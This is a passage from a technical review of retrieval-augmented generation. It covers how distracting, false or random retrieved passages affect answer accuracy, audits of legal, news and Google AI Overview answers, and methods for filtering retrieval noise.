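Amiraz and colleagues also trained models to resist distracting passages, fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B on 800 questions, each with its correct answer and five passages. In half the examples, one passage contained the answer and four were highly distracting. In the other half, all five were distracting. For comparison, they trained the same models on ordinary search results, with and without reranking.

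Hard training helped most on questions whose passages lacked the answer. On each of four question sets, accuracy on these questions was higher than with the best alternative, by 5.3 to 16.1 points for the 3B model and 3.6 to 11.0 points for the 8B model. When the passages contained the answer, the 8B model's accuracy was 0.2 to 3.9 points lower. Overall accuracy was up to 7.6 points higher for the 3B model and up to 2.6 points higher for the 8B model, though the 8B model did slightly worse on PopQA.

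For a third of the test cases, the researchers selected hard passages in the same way as they had for training. The 8B model's overall gains depend on those cases. On ordinary search results from Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, it scored 1.3 to 5.1 points below the better of the two models trained on ordinary results. Training on hard passages therefore suits a system whose searches often fail badly, but may slightly harm one whose searches usually work.

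The training also teaches the model to fall back on its parametric knowledge, because half of the examples reward a correct answer that none of the passages supports. This helps with trivia, but it produces unsupported answers in a system that should answer only from a client's files.

### Can noise help?

Cuconasu and colleagues reported that random passages could improve a model's answers. They gave four small models a gold passage from Wikipedia plus a varying number of other passages. A single distracting passage lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 56.4% to 42.8%. But four random passages placed before the gold one raised MPT's accuracy from 21.5% to 29.3%. Llama 2 fell to 48.6% with one random passage but rose to 58.6% with fourteen, while Falcon only got worse as random passages were added.

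The paper's headline figure, an improvement of up to 35%, comes from a more realistic test without a guaranteed gold passage. Llama 2 answered 18.7% of questions correctly with four search results, and 25.3% when the researchers added fifteen random passages. The gain is about 7 percentage points, or 35% of a low starting score. Reddit posts and strings of random words worked at least as well as Wikipedia text, so the improvement can't have come from the content of the added text. The researchers suggested that extra text might keep the model's attention from concentrating too narrowly.

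*The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) reproduced these results with the original set-up and then found a simpler explanation. The original prompt instructed models to answer in at most five tokens, or to reply "NO-RES" if the documents didn't contain the answer, and the program cut off every reply after 15 tokens. Many replies were cut short, and in others the model refused to answer even though it had the gold passage. Mazuryk and colleagues rewrote the instruction, put it in the chat format used to train the models, and allowed 100 tokens. The table compares accuracy with the gold passage alone and with fourteen random passages added.

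| Model | Original prompt and limit | Clearer prompt, 100 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | 60.9% → 61.0% | 81.3% → 78.9% |
| Llama 3 | 14.6% → 67.9% | 87.0% → 85.1% |
| Mistral | 75.9% → 72.4% | 85.7% → 84.4% |
| Falcon 3 | 71.3% → 68.6% | 85.7% → 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.6% → 52.3% | 87.1% → 86.8% |

Llama 3 gained so much from random text with the original prompt because the text happened to disrupt a formatting error. With only the gold passage, 73.6% of its replies contained blanks to fill in, such as a row of underscores followed by "extract max 5 tokens". Random passages still raised Llama 2's score from 54.7% to as much as 72.6% with the chat format and the longer limit but the old instruction. With the new instruction, it scored 81.3% on the gold passage alone, and random passages only lowered that. With a second new prompt, which let the model reply that it was unsure, random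 text raised Qwen2.5's accuracy by 2.2 points but lowered that of the other four models. Mazuryk and colleagues repeated the test on ordinary search results only with the original prompt, so the 35% figure hasn't been checked with the new ones, though it would probably shrink, given the other results.

*Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) claims more broadly that noise can help. Its test, NoiserBench, adds different kinds of noise to a gold passage and scores the answers to multiple-choice questions, averaged over seven question sets.

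| Added to the gold passage | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 86.6% | 86.5% |
| False passages | 45.6% | 34.0% |
| Same topic, no answer | 85.4% | 83.7% |
| Spelling errors | 84.0% | 83.8% |
| Off-topic passages | 88.7% | 86.6% |
| Web links or code | 86.9% | 88.1% |
| Random strings of words | 89.9% | 88.1% |

False passages clearly do harm, but the benefits from the last three kinds are small, between 0.1 and 3.3 points. Wu and colleagues found the gains statistically significant for web links, code and random words, and suggest that such noise leads to clearer reasoning and more standard answer formats. The evidence for this explanation is modest. In a manual comparison, an average of 37 replies in 100 were clearer with the noise and 31 without it.

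Formatting trouble may explain part of this result as well. On one question set, random words raised the average accuracy of eight models by 7.5 points, but most of that came from Llama-2-13B, which jumped from 29.3% to 72.3%. Its prompt already included the right passage, so the 29.3% score suggests that the model failed to give its choice in a usable form. The other seven models gained 2.4 points on average. Mazuryk and colleagues didn't rerun NoiserBench, so this gain remains unexplained, but it is too small and too dependent on the set-up to justify adding random words to a prompt.

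NoiserBench also makes same-topic passages look safer than they are. Each question's four answer options are the correct answer, "Uncertain", and two false answers of the kind that the false passages support. A model that takes a wrong date from a same-topic passage usually won't find that date among the options, so it has to choose again. Amiraz and colleagues collected free-form answers, so a model in their tests could give the wrong date.

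### How much noise, and how many passages

Unhelpful passages can lower accuracy by misleading the model or just by taking the place of useful text. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested a small model, FLAN-T5-base, with some retrieved passages replaced by random ones. As the chance of replacement rose from 10% to 30%, the average F1 score fell from 0.548 to 0.442, and the share of questions for which the search results still included the right source fell from 71.1% to 56.1%. Both fell by about a fifth, so the loss of useful passages can account for nearly all of the drop in F1, and the random passages themselves seem to have misled the model very little.

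Chen and colleagues kept some useful text in the prompt and raised the share of documents that were on topic but lacked the answer. ChatGPT's accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 90.0% as that share rose from zero to 60%, then dropped to 76.0% at 80%. *Magic Mushroom* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with a mixture of false, low-quality, unhelpful and irrelevant passages. Its prompts each contained ten passages. GPT-4 graded the answers, and the table shows those grades converted to a 0–100 scale.

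| Share of noise | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 84.1 | 81.9 | 84.3 |
| 50% | 73.9 | 75.0 | 79.8 |
| 70% | 59.9 | 68.3 | 74.2 |
| 90% | 44.9 | 58.8 | 52.2 |
| 100% | 18.0 | 28.9 | 14.2 |
| No retrieval | 36.8 | 54.8 | 41.2 |

Zhang and colleagues describe 50% noise as a critical threshold, after which the scores collapse. Scores may hold up until then partly because the good passages are paraphrases of one another, so at 50% noise the prompt still contains five versions of the right answer. Few real searches return that many. In the medical study by Kim and colleagues, only 22% of the passages were relevant, which would put that system on the steep part of the curve. The mix of noise also matters, since without the deliberately falsified passages the steep fall began only at about 90%.

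All six models in the main comparison above beat their closed-book scores when one of the ten passages was good, and fell below them when none was. Llama-3.1-8B also declined to answer less often with ten bad passages (5.9%) than with no passages (14.8%), so the lost answers became wrong answers rather than refusals. This amplification was worse for Qwen2.5-7B, whose score fell from 16.3 to 7.4 while its abstention rate fell from 65.6% to 45.2%.

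Retrieving more passages can lower the risk of having no good one, but each added passage is less likely to help than the one before. In *A Systems-Level Analysis*, going from four passages to five raised the share of questions with the right source from 80.7% to 83.4%. That could raise the average F1 score by at most 0.027, so a small loss on the other questions would cancel the gain. F1 peaked at 0.540 with three passages and fell to 0.426 with five. The fall may be due to truncation rather than distraction, because the model could read only 512 tokens and the question came last, so part of it may have been cut off in long prompts.

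*Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) tested models that can read much longer prompts. With E5, a strong retriever, accuracy on Natural Questions first rose with the number of passages, then levelled off or fell sharply. With the weaker BM25, accuracy mostly kept rising or declined only slightly. If the unhelpful passages had done no harm, E5 should have given better results throughout, because it found more of the right passages.

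Jin and colleagues isolated the harm from unhelpful passages by giving each model one gold passage and a growing number of unhelpful ones from different retrievers. Passages retrieved by E5 did more damage than those retrieved by BM25 or chosen at random. Gemini 1.5 Pro withstood random passages but not retrieved ones. Tests that hide a fact in long random text therefore make models look more robust than they are in RAG.

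The best number of passages depends on the model. *U-NIAH* (2025) describes GPT-4 as still improving with as many as 64 passages, while open models declined beyond a certain point. Jin and colleagues also tried putting the highest-ranked passages at the beginning and end of the list, because models tend to overlook the middle. This consistently improved accuracy with many passages but made almost no difference with few. However, the highest-ranked unhelpful passages are the most distracting, and this order also moves them to the positions the model attends to most.

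## How often do deployed systems go wrong in this way?

In most experiments so far, researchers chose or altered the passages, so the results show how much damage a bad passage can do but not how often a product's own search returns one. Audits of real products come closer to measuring that, but their headline error rates range from 9% to 45%. The rates differ largely because the audits count different failures, such as relying on a bad source, misreading a good one, or citing a page that doesn't support the answer. Counting unsupported citations also doesn't show how many answers are false, since an answer can be true even if the cited page doesn't support it.

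### Legal research tools

LexisNexis advertised that its AI research tool gave "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested that tool and two from its rival Thomson Reuters. They preregistered 202 legal questions so they couldn't later drop the ones the tools handled well. They ran the questions between March and May 2024 and graded every answer by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no authority for its main points.

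| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Ask Practical Law looks as safe as Lexis+ only because it so often failed to give a complete answer. Excluding incomplete answers, it hallucinated in about 46% of cases, close to Westlaw's 44% and more than twice the 21% for Lexis+. Westlaw wrote the longest answers, which gave it more chances to include an error.

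Many of the hallucinations came from misreading a good source. Westlaw's tool stated the opposite of what the Supreme Court decided in *Robers v. United States*, and in another case it presented the defendant's promise as the court's ruling. Other errors began with the search. When someone asked Lexis+ for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real case by a different judge. Magesh and colleagues think the search matched the name to a plaintiff called William Luther, which would be entity confusion. In a pilot test, Lexis+ also stated an abortion standard that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022, relying on a valid case that described an older, overruled one.

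The audit also tested GPT-4 without retrieval, which is unusual for a product audit. GPT-4 hallucinated more often than the legal tools did with retrieval. However, among questions that got a direct answer, the two Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. The comparison also favours the tools, because the prompt told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which encourages guessing. Only Westlaw's tool appeared to run on GPT-4, so differences between GPT-4 and the other two tools may partly reflect different models rather than retrieval.

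The 33% figure is still widely used, but it describes a product from spring 2024. LexisNexis released a second version of its own tool soon after the test.

### News answers

Checking citations can avoid most disputes about what is true. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a March 2025 test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. Researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. When the tools couldn't identify an article, they seldom declined to answer and instead gave wrong or speculative answers. Several invented links or cited copies on other sites. Paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than free ones.

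The researchers chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results. Some of the publishers block AI companies' crawlers, so a tool may not have been permitted to read the page, but it could still have declined to answer. The test measures whether a tool can trace a text to its source, and a tool that does this badly might still summarise the news correctly. The models tested included Grok-2 and an early Grok-3, which xAI has since replaced.

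In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. They judged 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45%. The most common significant problems were with sourcing, including missing sources and sources that didn't support the claim, and affected 31% of answers. Accuracy problems followed at 20%, then missing context at 14%.

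Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 15% to 24% for the other three assistants. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini used a satirical radio segment as serious evidence, then linked to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information. Fixing either the choice of source or the citation would have left the other error in place.

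The 20% figure for accuracy is the closest to a rate of false answers. Problems other than sourcing were most common in fast-moving stories. They affected 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, but only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Outdated passages could explain part of that gap, since an early death toll is soon wrong even if it was accurate when published.

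The method may have raised the rate of sourcing problems. Each question came with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which could lead an assistant to choose an unsuitable article or attribute a claim falsely. The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, including extra ones that individual broadcasters added. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. All of these figures describe the assistants of mid-2025, which have since moved to newer models.

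### Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that a Gemini model writes from search results and Google shows above the ordinary links. At the request of *The New York Times*, the AI company Oumi tested them on 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The Overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, according to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), The Star's reprint of the newspaper's report.

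Users were more likely to get a correct answer in February than in October, but less likely to be able to confirm it by following the links. The share of correct answers that linked to pages that didn't fully support them rose from 37% to 56%. As a result, the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%.

The wrong answers came both from bad sources and from misreadings of good ones. An Overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, when the right year was 1986. Of the three pages it cited, one didn't give the date, one was inexact, and the third, Wikipedia, gave both years. For the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, the Overview linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's list of inductees, which includes him, but stated that there was no record of his induction.

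A source can also be false on purpose. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post claiming that he had won a hot-dog-eating contest, which he had made up. A day later, Google ranked him first among technology journalists known for eating hot dogs. This is almost certainly amplification, because a model answering from memory could not have known about the contest. Like the false summary about Ashley MacIsaac, this case shows that the harm occurs but not how often. Google dismissed most such examples as searches that people wouldn't make.

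Google also objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble real searches. The errors probably explain only part of the result, since an estimated 3% of the questions contain errors and the Overviews were wrong on 9%. The objection about realism is stronger, but a larger study partly addresses it by using searches that were popular at the time.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Google showed an Overview for 13.7% of them. The researchers had a language model split the Overviews into 98,020 single claims and compare each with the text of every page that its Overview cited. They found that 11.0% of the claims lacked proper support. The cited pages didn't mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed with one another on 1.4%.

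One contradicted claim was that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon. According to the cited page, it loops around the Moon without entering orbit, so the error was a misreading of a good source. The claims that the cited pages didn't mention are harder to interpret, because they may be true statements from the model's memory, inventions, or facts from a page that Google used but didn't cite.

The 11.0% figure may be too high. The researchers didn't collect text from social media and video sites, which supplied 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages had also often changed by the time the researchers saved them. But human reviewers agreed with the model's verdict on 98 of 100 sampled claims, and in the other two the model rated the claim as better supported than it was.

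The error rate also looks much lower when counted per claim than per answer. The average Overview contained about 13 claims, and 58% of Overviews had at least one that failed the check. Magesh and colleagues counted a whole answer as a hallucination if any part of it was wrong, so their 33% isn't directly comparable with Google's per-claim rate of 11%.

Even two audits of the same product can differ greatly. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026, and Overviews appeared for 96.4% of them. A program compared 12,175 statements with their cited pages and classified 47.1% as supported. Correcting for the program's strictness raised the estimate to 56.7% (95% interval 45.3% to 68.6%). Xu and colleagues, however, found support for 94.8% of the claims in their health category.

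Differences in method probably explain much of this gap. The statements Agnoli and colleagues checked averaged about 41 words, so each may contain several claims. A statement with three claims, each with an independent 11% chance of lacking support, would fail about 30% of the time. Xu and colleagues also accepted support from any page the Overview cited, while Agnoli and colleagues checked only the pages attached to the statement. Finally, Xu and colleagues had only 74 health Overviews, from trending searches, whereas the health questions in the later study were often long and described a patient's situation.

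Agnoli and colleagues also checked the Overviews against criteria that doctors wrote for each question. For 2,065 questions, these criteria listed at least one specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the Overviews for those questions contained at least one such claim. GPT-4.1 did the grading, and its grades matched doctors' grades about as well as doctors' grades matched one another. This is better evidence of harmful answers than the citation figures, though it covers only questions where doctors expected a particular mistake.

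Whether the cited pages supported an Overview was unrelated to its score (a correlation of 0.01), and Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. This may be because Gemini answers largely from its parametric knowledge, or because the system writes the answer first and then looks for matching pages. In either case, many of the errors might have occurred without the search. Agnoli and colleagues point out that only a comparison with Gemini's answers without retrieval could settle this.

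It's also unclear whether the Overviews use worse sources than people would find for themselves. Xu and colleagues scored the credibility of websites from 0 to 1. The cited sites averaged 0.73, compared with 0.62 for all the links on the first page. But the top three links averaged 0.75, and people mostly read the top few. Agnoli and colleagues found the cited pages slightly worse than the top five results on four of six quality criteria. The differences are small, and a page from a credible site can still be wrong or irrelevant to the question.

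### The same model with and without search

Researchers usually can't turn off search in a finished product, but they can when they test the underlying model. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 950 difficult questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Each model answered a question and two follow-ups, with instructions to cite a source for its factual claims. Another model then searched the web, read the sources and judged whether they supported a sample of the claims. For programming, it counted replies that included invented packages or functions instead of judging individual claims.

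The table shows the hallucination rates without and with web search for the two models tested both ways.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal cases | 33.5% → 35.6% | 44.8% → 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% → 52.6% | 84.0% → 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% → 48.8% | 85.6% → 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% → 15.8% | 25.7% → 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% → 38.2% | 60.0% → 30.2% |

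Search clearly helped on average. The two increases, for GPT-5.2 on law and Opus 4.5 on programming, are small enough that chance could explain them, so they are weak evidence of amplification. But search brought no clear benefit in either case.

The averages probably overstate how much search improved factual accuracy, because a model without search has to cite sources from memory, and a true claim with a wrong citation counts as a hallucination. On the research questions, search cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, and the share that the source didn't support from 73.8% to 51.6%. With search, the model usually cited a real paper but often attributed something to it that wasn't there. Many papers were available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the search results.

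Errors also carried over within a conversation. Depending on the model, 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in the first reply reappeared later. A model's earlier answer is part of its prompt, so a false statement there can mislead the model much as a false retrieved passage does.

*HalluHard* appeared in February 2026, and newer models have since replaced both models in the table, so the exact rates are out of date. The gap between finding a real source and reporting it correctly may last longer, especially if products still can't open the full document.

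Laboratories report much better figures, mainly because the tests they use are easier. According to Fan and colleagues, GPT-5 with reasoning and web search reached 95.1% on SimpleQA. About 3% of that test's reference answers are wrong, so there is little room left to improve. On LongFact, which asks for long answers about well-documented subjects, OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of around 1% for its GPT-5 models even without browsing. Search can hardly lower that rate, but bad retrieved passages could still raise it.

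Google's own analysis found that Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time by itself, and The Star reports that Google says AI Overviews do better because they search first. The 9% error rate that Oumi found for the Overviews is consistent with that, although The Star doesn't name Google's test and the questions may have been different. If the questions were equivalent, search reduced errors by 19 percentage points overall.

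That net gain could still hide some amplification, since search might have corrected 28% of the answers and spoiled 9%. The error rate with retrieval sets an upper limit on the share of answers that search spoiled, because it includes every spoiled answer. For the Overviews on SimpleQA, that limit is 9%. To find the true figure, an auditor would need to compare each answer with a closed-book answer to the same question, as in the evaluation by medical experts.

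Most audits also lack a human baseline. People who read the first few search results sometimes choose a bad page or misread a good one, and none of these studies measured how often. Without that number, we can't tell whether a system with a 9% error rate is more or less accurate than people searching for themselves. The answer probably depends on the question, because finding a singer's birthday takes much less skill than finding the current law on bankruptcy deadlines.

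### Which component failed?

Kim and Lee (2025), in *Where Does Legal AI Fail?*, show how a more informative audit might work. They built their own systems instead of testing a product, which let them change one component at a time. They used 1,039 questions that Korean citizens had sent to the finance ministry, each with an official's answer that cited the relevant laws. They combined three search methods, two rerankers and two models (GPT-4o and the Korean model EXAONE-3.5) to make twelve systems, and also ran both models without retrieval.

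Because the researchers knew which laws the officials had cited, they could check the search separately from the answer. Citizens describe their problems in everyday words, while statutes use technical ones, and for 52% of the queries even the best search method found none of the cited laws in its first 200 results. No reranker working from those results could have moved the right law to the top.

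The reranker then chose 20 passages for the model to read. With the best search method, it raised the share of the relevant laws in the top 20 from 17% to 29%. In all six systems that used GPT-4o, queries whose relevant laws ranked higher were significantly less likely to get a wrong answer. This doesn't prove that better ranking prevents errors, since some questions may be easier both to find laws for and to answer.

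With retrieval, GPT-4o's share of fully correct answers rose from 10.4% in the closed-book run to between 12.5% and 13.8%, depending on the system, and its share of clearly wrong answers fell from 48.5% to between 41.2% and 43.4%. EXAONE's share of clearly wrong answers fell much further, from 58.6% to between 24.2% and 28.0%, but most of the answers that were no longer clearly wrong became inconclusive, meaning that the automatic grader changed its verdict when the order of the two answers was reversed.

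Without retrieval, EXAONE reached the same legal conclusion as the official in 20.6% of cases. With retrieval, it did so less often in all six systems, in 14.4% to 18.2% of cases. This may be amplification, which an audit would have missed without a closed-book baseline. However, EXAONE also gave more fully correct answers with retrieval, and the grader was often inconsistent, so human lawyers need to check the result.

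Kim and Lee report that finding more of the relevant laws in the first 200 results can make answers worse, because the model gets too much information. This explanation is unlikely, since the model read only 20 of those passages however many relevant laws the search found. Four of the 36 statistical tests of the effect were significant, and chance alone would produce about two.

The study's labels for the causes of errors are weaker evidence than its comparison of components. GPT-4o assigned the labels, attributing about 72% of the errors in its own answers to misinterpreting the law and 27% to retrieving the wrong one. But the grading prompt contained only the question and the two answers, not the retrieved laws, so GPT-4o couldn't distinguish a model that had misread the right law from one that had never received it. The search's high failure rate suggests that models often didn't receive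 the right law.

The better method would be to sort the queries by whether a relevant law reached the 20 passages, then compare each group's answers with the closed-book answers to the same queries. The researchers already had the data for this. The comparison would give the gain from a successful search and the loss from a failed one, the two numbers in the break-even formula. Supplying the correct law for the failed searches would also show how many of those errors better retrieval could fix. A company that sells a legal or medical assistant could run the same comparison on its own system because it can turn the search off, which an outside auditor usually can't do.

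## Why is retrieval noise hard to filter out?

Filters score each retrieved passage and drop those below a threshold before the model reads any of them. Filtering often helps, but it leaves much of the noise in place and sometimes removes the passage that the model needed.

### The passages that survive

A filter affects which unhelpful passages reach the model as well as how many. It can easily remove a history of Android from the results for a question about Han Solo, but a passage with the right name and topic but the wrong date may score nearly as high as the right passage. The remaining noise is therefore more misleading on average, as Amiraz and colleagues found with reranking.

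Noise is harder to filter out in large collections. Suppose only one irrelevant passage in a million resembles the question more closely than the right passage. An index of 21 million passages, like the one Karpukhin and colleagues built, would then contain about 21 such passages, enough to fill the top 20 results. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) cites earlier evidence that vector retrievers return more false matches as the index grows, and get worse faster than methods based on individual words.

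Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, built an early filter that tries to detect failed searches. They trained T5-large, a model with 0.77 billion parameters, to score each passage's relevance from −1 to 1. On PopQA, the scores lead to one of three actions:

- Correct: if at least one passage scores above 0.59, the system cuts the documents into strips of a few sentences and keeps the relevant strips.
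- Incorrect: if every passage scores below −0.99, the system discards them all and searches the web.
- Ambiguous: in all other cases, it uses both the strips and the web results.

The lower threshold is very close to the minimum score, so the system discards its search results only when the evaluator is almost certain they are useless. The evaluator assessed the search results correctly for 84.3% of PopQA questions, compared with 58.0% to 64.7% for the ChatGPT of the time. With Llama 2 7B, the full method raised accuracy from 50.5% to 54.9% on PopQA, and from 48.9% to 59.5% on a set of true-or-false health claims. Part of the gain came from extra text, since adding web results to ordinary RAG raised its PopQA score to 52.2%.

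Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, rebuilt the system with free components and a different answering model. On 1,385 PopQA questions about obscure subjects, accuracy rose from 51.4% to 54.4%, or about 42 more correct answers, in a single run. Yalavarthi also traced the evaluator's scores to individual words in nine examples and found that it mainly matched names. For a question about Henry Feilden's occupation, the word "Henry" raised the score of Feilden's own article and lowered that of an article about mitochondria. The training may explain this, because Yan and colleagues used passages from the subject's Wikipedia article as the good examples, so a matching name reliably indicated a good passage.

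Nine examples are weak evidence, but some of the results by question type fit them. On 40 questions about religion, the evaluator's most common verdict was "Correct", yet the system answered only two correctly. The passages probably named the right person without mentioning the person's religion. The evaluator also gave a low score to an accurate document about who directed *Titanic*, perhaps because its training data contained few film titles. A filter that matches names also protects poorly against entity confusion, because it would accept a passage about a film with the same name as a band.

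### Relevant and false

A relevance score measures whether a passage bears on the question, and a false passage can be fully relevant. A passage that names New York as the host of the 2004 Olympics answers the question of where they were held as directly as one that names Athens. A good relevance filter should even rank the New York passage above a true passage about the games that doesn't name the host city.

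A filter needs knowledge from outside a retrieved document to detect a falsehood in it, but a system usually searches because it lacks that knowledge. A filter that relies on a model's parametric knowledge therefore works best where the search was least necessary. It would probably reject a false claim about New York, but it might also reject a true report that a drug's recommended dose changed last month. On obscure subjects, it would have little basis for rejecting anything.

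Another option is to judge the source instead of the claim. *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG* (Liu, Lin and Liu, 2026) mentions CrAM, a method that adjusts the model's attention to each document according to the document's credibility. The corrective system of Yan and colleagues uses a simpler approach, which prioritizes web pages from authoritative sites such as Wikipedia.

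By Bayes' rule, a source that is right with probability $r$ should shift the log odds between two possible answers by

$$\ln\frac{r}{1-r}$$

If credibility weighting uses the log-odds that a source is right, a source that is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. One source of the first kind therefore outweighs seven independent sources of the second. This weighting could prevent several poor websites from outvoting one good reference work, as they can under simple counting.

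The hard part is estimating $r$ for a particular claim. A site's general reputation is only a rough guide. For example, the Wikipedia page behind Google's error about Bob Marley's home contained both the right year and the wrong one. Credibility also doesn't help when a passage is true but about something else. A company's 2022 annual report is an excellent source, but it gives the wrong answer to a question about 2023.

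### What a strict filter throws away

Every filter keeps some unhelpful passages and discards some useful ones, and moving its threshold reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. Suppose that searches for many questions return 1,000 passages, of which 20% are useful, close to the 22% that medical experts judged relevant in the study by Kim and colleagues. Suppose also that the filter's scores for useful and unhelpful passages follow two bell curves with the same spread, and that the useful ones score 1.5 standard deviations higher on average.

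| Filter | Useful passages kept / lost | Unhelpful passages kept / removed | Useful share of what remains | Chance of keeping both of two needed passages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 200 / 0 | 800 / 0 | 20% | 100% |
| Lenient | 187 / 13 | 400 / 400 | 32% | 87% |
| Medium | 155 / 45 | 181 / 619 | 46% | 60% |
| Strict | 100 / 100 | 53 / 747 | 65% | 25% |
| Very strict | 45 / 155 | 10 / 790 | 82% | 5% |

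The lenient filter removes about 30 unhelpful passages for every useful one it loses. Moving from the lenient filter to the medium one removes seven unhelpful passages for each additional useful one lost. Moving from medium to strict removes only two, even though the remaining text looks cleanest after that step.

The best filtering threshold depends on how many good passages each question has. Losing the last good passage did far more damage in *Magic Mushroom* than adding one highly distracting passage did in the tests by Amiraz and colleagues. A filter should therefore be lenient if a question typically has only one good passage, but it can be much stricter if several good passages repeat the same fact.

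Filtering sentences instead of whole passages lets a system keep the useful part of a mixed document. Some researchers shorten documents before the model reads them for the same reason. Sentence selection seems to account for most of the corrective system's improvement. When Yan and colleagues passed on whole documents instead of selected strips, accuracy with Llama 2 fell from 54.9% to 49.8%, slightly below ordinary RAG. When they treated "Incorrect" cases as "Ambiguous", so that the system never completely abandoned its first results, accuracy fell by only 0.5 points. But sentence selection can remove context that the selected sentences need. For example, "He was born there in 1954" is useless without the sentence that names him and the place.

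Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch-Slice*, trained a component to predict where the relevant text starts and ends. A simple program then copies those spans word for word and removes everything else. Unlike a summary, the result can't contain invented text. If the component keeps the needed evidence with probability $q$, the researchers give a lower limit on accuracy:

$$P(\text{correct})\ \ge\ q\cdot P(\text{correct}\mid\text{evidence})$$

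If the evidence remains in 80% of cases ($q = 0.8$) and the model answers 90% of those correctly, accuracy is at least 72%. It could be higher because the model may get some of the other 20% right by guessing or by using what it learned in training.

With Qwen2.5-7B as the answering model, the method raised the average score on six question sets from 19.1% to 33.0%, but the baseline is suspiciously low. On Natural Questions, it scored 13.4%, whereas the slightly larger Llama model that Hu and colleagues tested scored 17.4% without documents and 38.2% with ordinary retrieval. The set-ups differed, but the baseline result looks more like that of a model with no documents than one with noisy documents. Qwen reached 32.8% with the filter, which is also below Llama's score without one, so the filter may account for little of the improvement.

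A filter can also turn passages down instead of deleting them. Chen, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *ReFilter*, keep the retrieved text out of the prompt and add it to the model's internal state as a weighted sum of token vectors. Each token $j$ gets a weight between 0 and 1:

$$\gamma_j=\sigma\left(w^{\top}[c_j;h]+a\right)$$

Here $c_j$ is the token's vector, $h$ is the model's current state, $w$ and $a$ are learned, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The method multiplies this value by a second learned weight that depends on the token's position in the results.

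The ReFilter method gave Llama-3-8B an average F1 score of 36.9 over four question sets when it was trained on each set, compared with 30.3 for ordinary RAG. When trained only on general data, it scored 33.3. On two of the other three models, it scored slightly below ordinary RAG with general training (34.2 against 34.3 for Qwen2.5-14B, and 25.7 against 26.0 for Llama-3.2-1B), although ordinary RAG needed no training. Much of the larger gain may therefore come from training on similar questions. ReFilter also lost less accuracy than its rivals when irrelevant medical articles replaced a third or two-thirds of the retrieved text. But medical text is easy to recognise as irrelevant to general questions, so this test doesn't show how well the method handles passages that resemble answers.

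### Passages that work only together

Some passages are useful only in combination with others. For the question "Where was the director of *Titanic* born?", one passage might name James Cameron as the director, and another might give his birthplace as Kapuskasing, Ontario, without mentioning the film. A filter that scores each passage separately has no good basis for keeping the second. If its threshold is low enough to keep Cameron's birthplace, it will probably also keep the birthplaces of the film's actors.

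A filter could score combinations of passages instead, but twenty passages form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The test for sufficient context avoids this by judging all the passages together, but it gives only a single label and doesn't identify which passages to remove.

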